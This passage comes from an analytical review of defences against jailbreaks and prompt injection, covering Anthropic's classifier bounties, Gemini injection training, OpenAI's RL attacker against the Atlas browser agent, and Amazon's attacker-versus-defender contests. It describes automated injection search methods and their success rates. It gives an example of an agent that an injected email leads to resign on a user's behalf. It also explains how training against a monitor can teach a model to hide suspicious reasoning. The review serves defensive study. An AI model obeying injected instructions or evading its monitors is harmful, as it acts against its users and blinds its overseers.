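One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to rank it first for robustness. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the older pair's rate of 0.019. Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate. That is better evidence of progress, although Anthropic changed the bounty rules and four of the eight questions before testing the last two designs, and the designs guarded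 different versions of Claude.

Time to failure shows a similar pattern. The four universal jailbreaks against the older pair took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one against the whole-exchange classifier took 100 hours. Redwood's contractors needed less than an hour to get past its injury classifier, though on a very different task.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

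Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and they list automated red teaming and targeted synthetic data as ways to improve future classifiers. Anthropic's papers are good evidence that a detector trained largely on synthetic data can work in a real product, but they offer little evidence about steering that data toward the detector's misses over many rounds. The main gains in the second paper came from showing the detector more of the conversation and from combining classifiers.

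Outsiders can attack the finished product, but they cannot inspect the training data, and Anthropic withholds some details of the method for security reasons. They also cannot tell how many refusals in real traffic were mistakes, because the published rates combine correct and incorrect refusals.

### Old attacks and new ones against Gemini

An AI assistant that reads a user's email may find a message with instructions from an attacker, such as an order to forward private data. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini model to ignore such instructions.

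The team built long artificial conversations containing a secret, such as a passport number, then used three automated methods to search for text that would make Gemini send the secret to the attacker. In the first, one model proposed injections and another criticised them. The second added random tokens and kept those that helped. The third, called TAP, branched out from the most promising rewrites. A language model expanded the successful injections into thousands more. For each injection, the team generated a correct response, in which Gemini carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker. They trained Gemini on these responses and then applied reinforcement learning.

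Prompt injection suits such a loop because success is easy to verify. A program only has to check whether Gemini made the forbidden call with the right secret and the attacker's address.

Shi and colleagues also kept some tools, such as the calendar, out of the training data, which did include email. The table shows how often each method's best injection succeeded on conversations the method had not used in its search. For both versions of Gemini, the attacker searched against the model under test.

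| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Proposer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training seems to have stopped nearly all the attacks with random tokens, but TAP still succeeded almost every time with the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues had earlier tried 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, which worked 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on the retrained one. They say they would have overestimated Gemini's robustness had they stopped there. They went on to let the attacker adapt to the retrained model, which HASTE did not do.

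The gap between 18 and 94.6 percent somewhat exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the lower figure covers a whole set of injections and the higher one covers only the best that TAP found. But an attacker needs only one good injection, so the higher figure is closer to the real risk. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that many published defences were much weaker against attackers who adapted to them.

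An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three attack methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations, injections designed for the undefended model worked better than injections designed for the defended one. They suspect that some defences gave the attacker a poor signal to learn from without removing the weakness, much as one-step adversarial training did with image classifiers. Testers therefore need to try both kinds of injection on a defended model.

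The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways and no version of Gemini 2.5 without the training was included. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability may have made it easier to manipulate in plain language. If so, the training did more than the table shows.

In the calendar test, telling the model in its prompt not to reveal private information worked better against TAP than training did. This warning lowered TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2 percent on the trained Gemini 2.5. However, it may also stop the assistant from sharing private information with someone the user trusts, which users sometimes want. The team cites Gemini's high rating on a public leaderboard, where people compare chat models' answers, as evidence that training did not harm its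 usefulness. That rating would probably not show whether the assistant had become too suspicious of legitimate instructions in a document.

Google DeepMind runs this loop internally, using its own staff and attack programs. Outsiders can repeat the attacks on the public model, but they don't have the training data or a version of Gemini 2.5 that was not trained on it. The published tests also leave out the safeguards Google adds around Gemini in its products, so the success rates are not estimates of how often real attacks work.

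### An attacker trained against the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the arrangement closest to a full generator-detector loop, although here too the trained defender is the assistant rather than a separate detector. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent.

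The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns everything the agent did, including the agent's written reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and can repeat this several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. In one example, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

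OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and that the company had already released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. But the post doesn't give the attack success rate before or after the update, the number of rounds, how many legitimate instructions the new agent ignores, or any measure of the attacks' variety. Tava's generators succeeded more and more often while their attacks became more alike, so a steady supply of successful attacks would not rule out a loss of variety.

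OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders but may also lead it to different weaknesses from those they would find. OpenAI says it can feed techniques seen in real attacks into the loop, which would reduce this mismatch and keep the loop from being fully closed. The post does not show how much of the training data comes from such attacks.

The browser company Brave warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks of this kind (Fortune, 2025). This fits OpenAI's expectation that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, but the warning is not a test of the updated agent.

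### Keeping a monitor out of training

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that during training it keeps a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from automated graders. Such a rule matters because people also read this reasoning to check on the model. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model could improve its score by omitting it and behaving as before, and people would then learn less from reading the rest.

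A detector can lose its value as a monitor in the same way. An assistant trained against a detector's verdicts learns to produce whatever the detector accepts, so fewer flags may mean either that the assistant behaves better or that it has found the detector's blind spots. In one test of DACE, for example, GPT-4o counted far more successful attacks than the judge that supplied the reward.

Google DeepMind's method of selecting training data for Gemini raises a milder form of this problem. To select correct responses, the team used a classifier that compares the user's request with the model's response and rejects responses that the request doesn't explain. The team had also tested this classifier as a defence. A developer who used it for both purposes would be monitoring a model trained on responses that the same classifier had approved. A different classifier that wasn't used to select training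 data would give more independent evidence.

### Separate attackers and defenders

In the contests described so far, the defender's owner chose the attackers, set the rules or did both. Amazon divided attack and defense among universities. According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the company funded five teams to build automated attackers and five to build safe coding assistants, and the two groups competed in a series of tournaments. The ACTION Institute, whose members included some of the contestants, says that the attackers held live, multi-turn conversations with the assistants. Amazon supplied the 8-billion-parameter coding model that the defenders started from.

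*Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the loop that a defending team at Virginia Tech used to train its assistant to write code without security flaws and refuse requests for malicious software. The opposing teams found the assistant's failures, and the Virginia Tech team used them to decide what training data to generate.

After the second tournament and some practice runs, the team collected every conversation in which its model had produced insecure code. A language model identified three techniques the attacker had used in each. An algorithm sorted the resulting 983 techniques into seven groups, such as gradual escalation and splitting a request into pieces. For each failed conversation, the team then generated three new ones. Each combined a technique from the original with two from other groups and added three kinds of security flaw seen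 elsewhere.

This method broadens the training data more than rewording the failed conversations would, but it can only recombine techniques that some opponent has already used. There are seven groups because of a setting in the sorting algorithm, so the number is not evidence that only seven kinds of attack exist.

The team tried to prevent repetition by accepting a new prompt only if its average similarity to existing prompts in its category was below 0.7. However, even an exact copy can pass this test. If a category holds 100 prompts, and one of them has an average similarity of 0.6 to the other 99, a copy of that prompt would score about 0.604. A limit on similarity to the nearest existing prompt would catch the copy.

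To check its labels, the team ran the assistant's code in each new conversation through Amazon CodeGuru, a program that looks for security flaws. If CodeGuru found one, a language model repaired the code and CodeGuru checked it again. But the team had also used CodeGuru's list of flaws to decide which kinds of insecure code to cover. A flaw missing from that list could therefore be absent from the planned categories and also pass the check, unless an opponent exposed it.

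Virginia Tech came second in the first tournament and first in the second. Zeng and colleagues also report that their models beat Claude, Gemini Pro and CodeLlama on standard benchmarks. Yet opponents and practice attackers drew insecure code from the team's model about 330 times, judging by the 983 techniques at three per conversation, so even a tournament winner had plenty of failures left to study. The miss rate can't be calculated without the total number of conversations, and the benchmark results may come from a later version of the model.

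The repeated contests also showed that training the model to write safer code could make it worse at refusing malicious requests, and vice versa. Zeng and colleagues say they recognised this only late in development. They credit their progress more to better data than to a more complex training method, but the improvements based on failures from the second tournament came too late to explain their win in it.

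The rankings kept changing. A team from the Czech Technical University in Prague won the last round before the finals, according to CTU, and then finished second. SiliconANGLE (2025) names a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winning defender and one from Purdue University as the winning attacker. New attacks may have exposed weaknesses that earlier rounds missed, but the defenders also changed, and small differences in score could have decided the order. Rankings alone can't separate these explanations. To measure progress, Amazon would need to run each saved defender against each saved attacker, as FORK did with its guardrails. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* scheduled a second challenge, on software agents, to run until October 2026.
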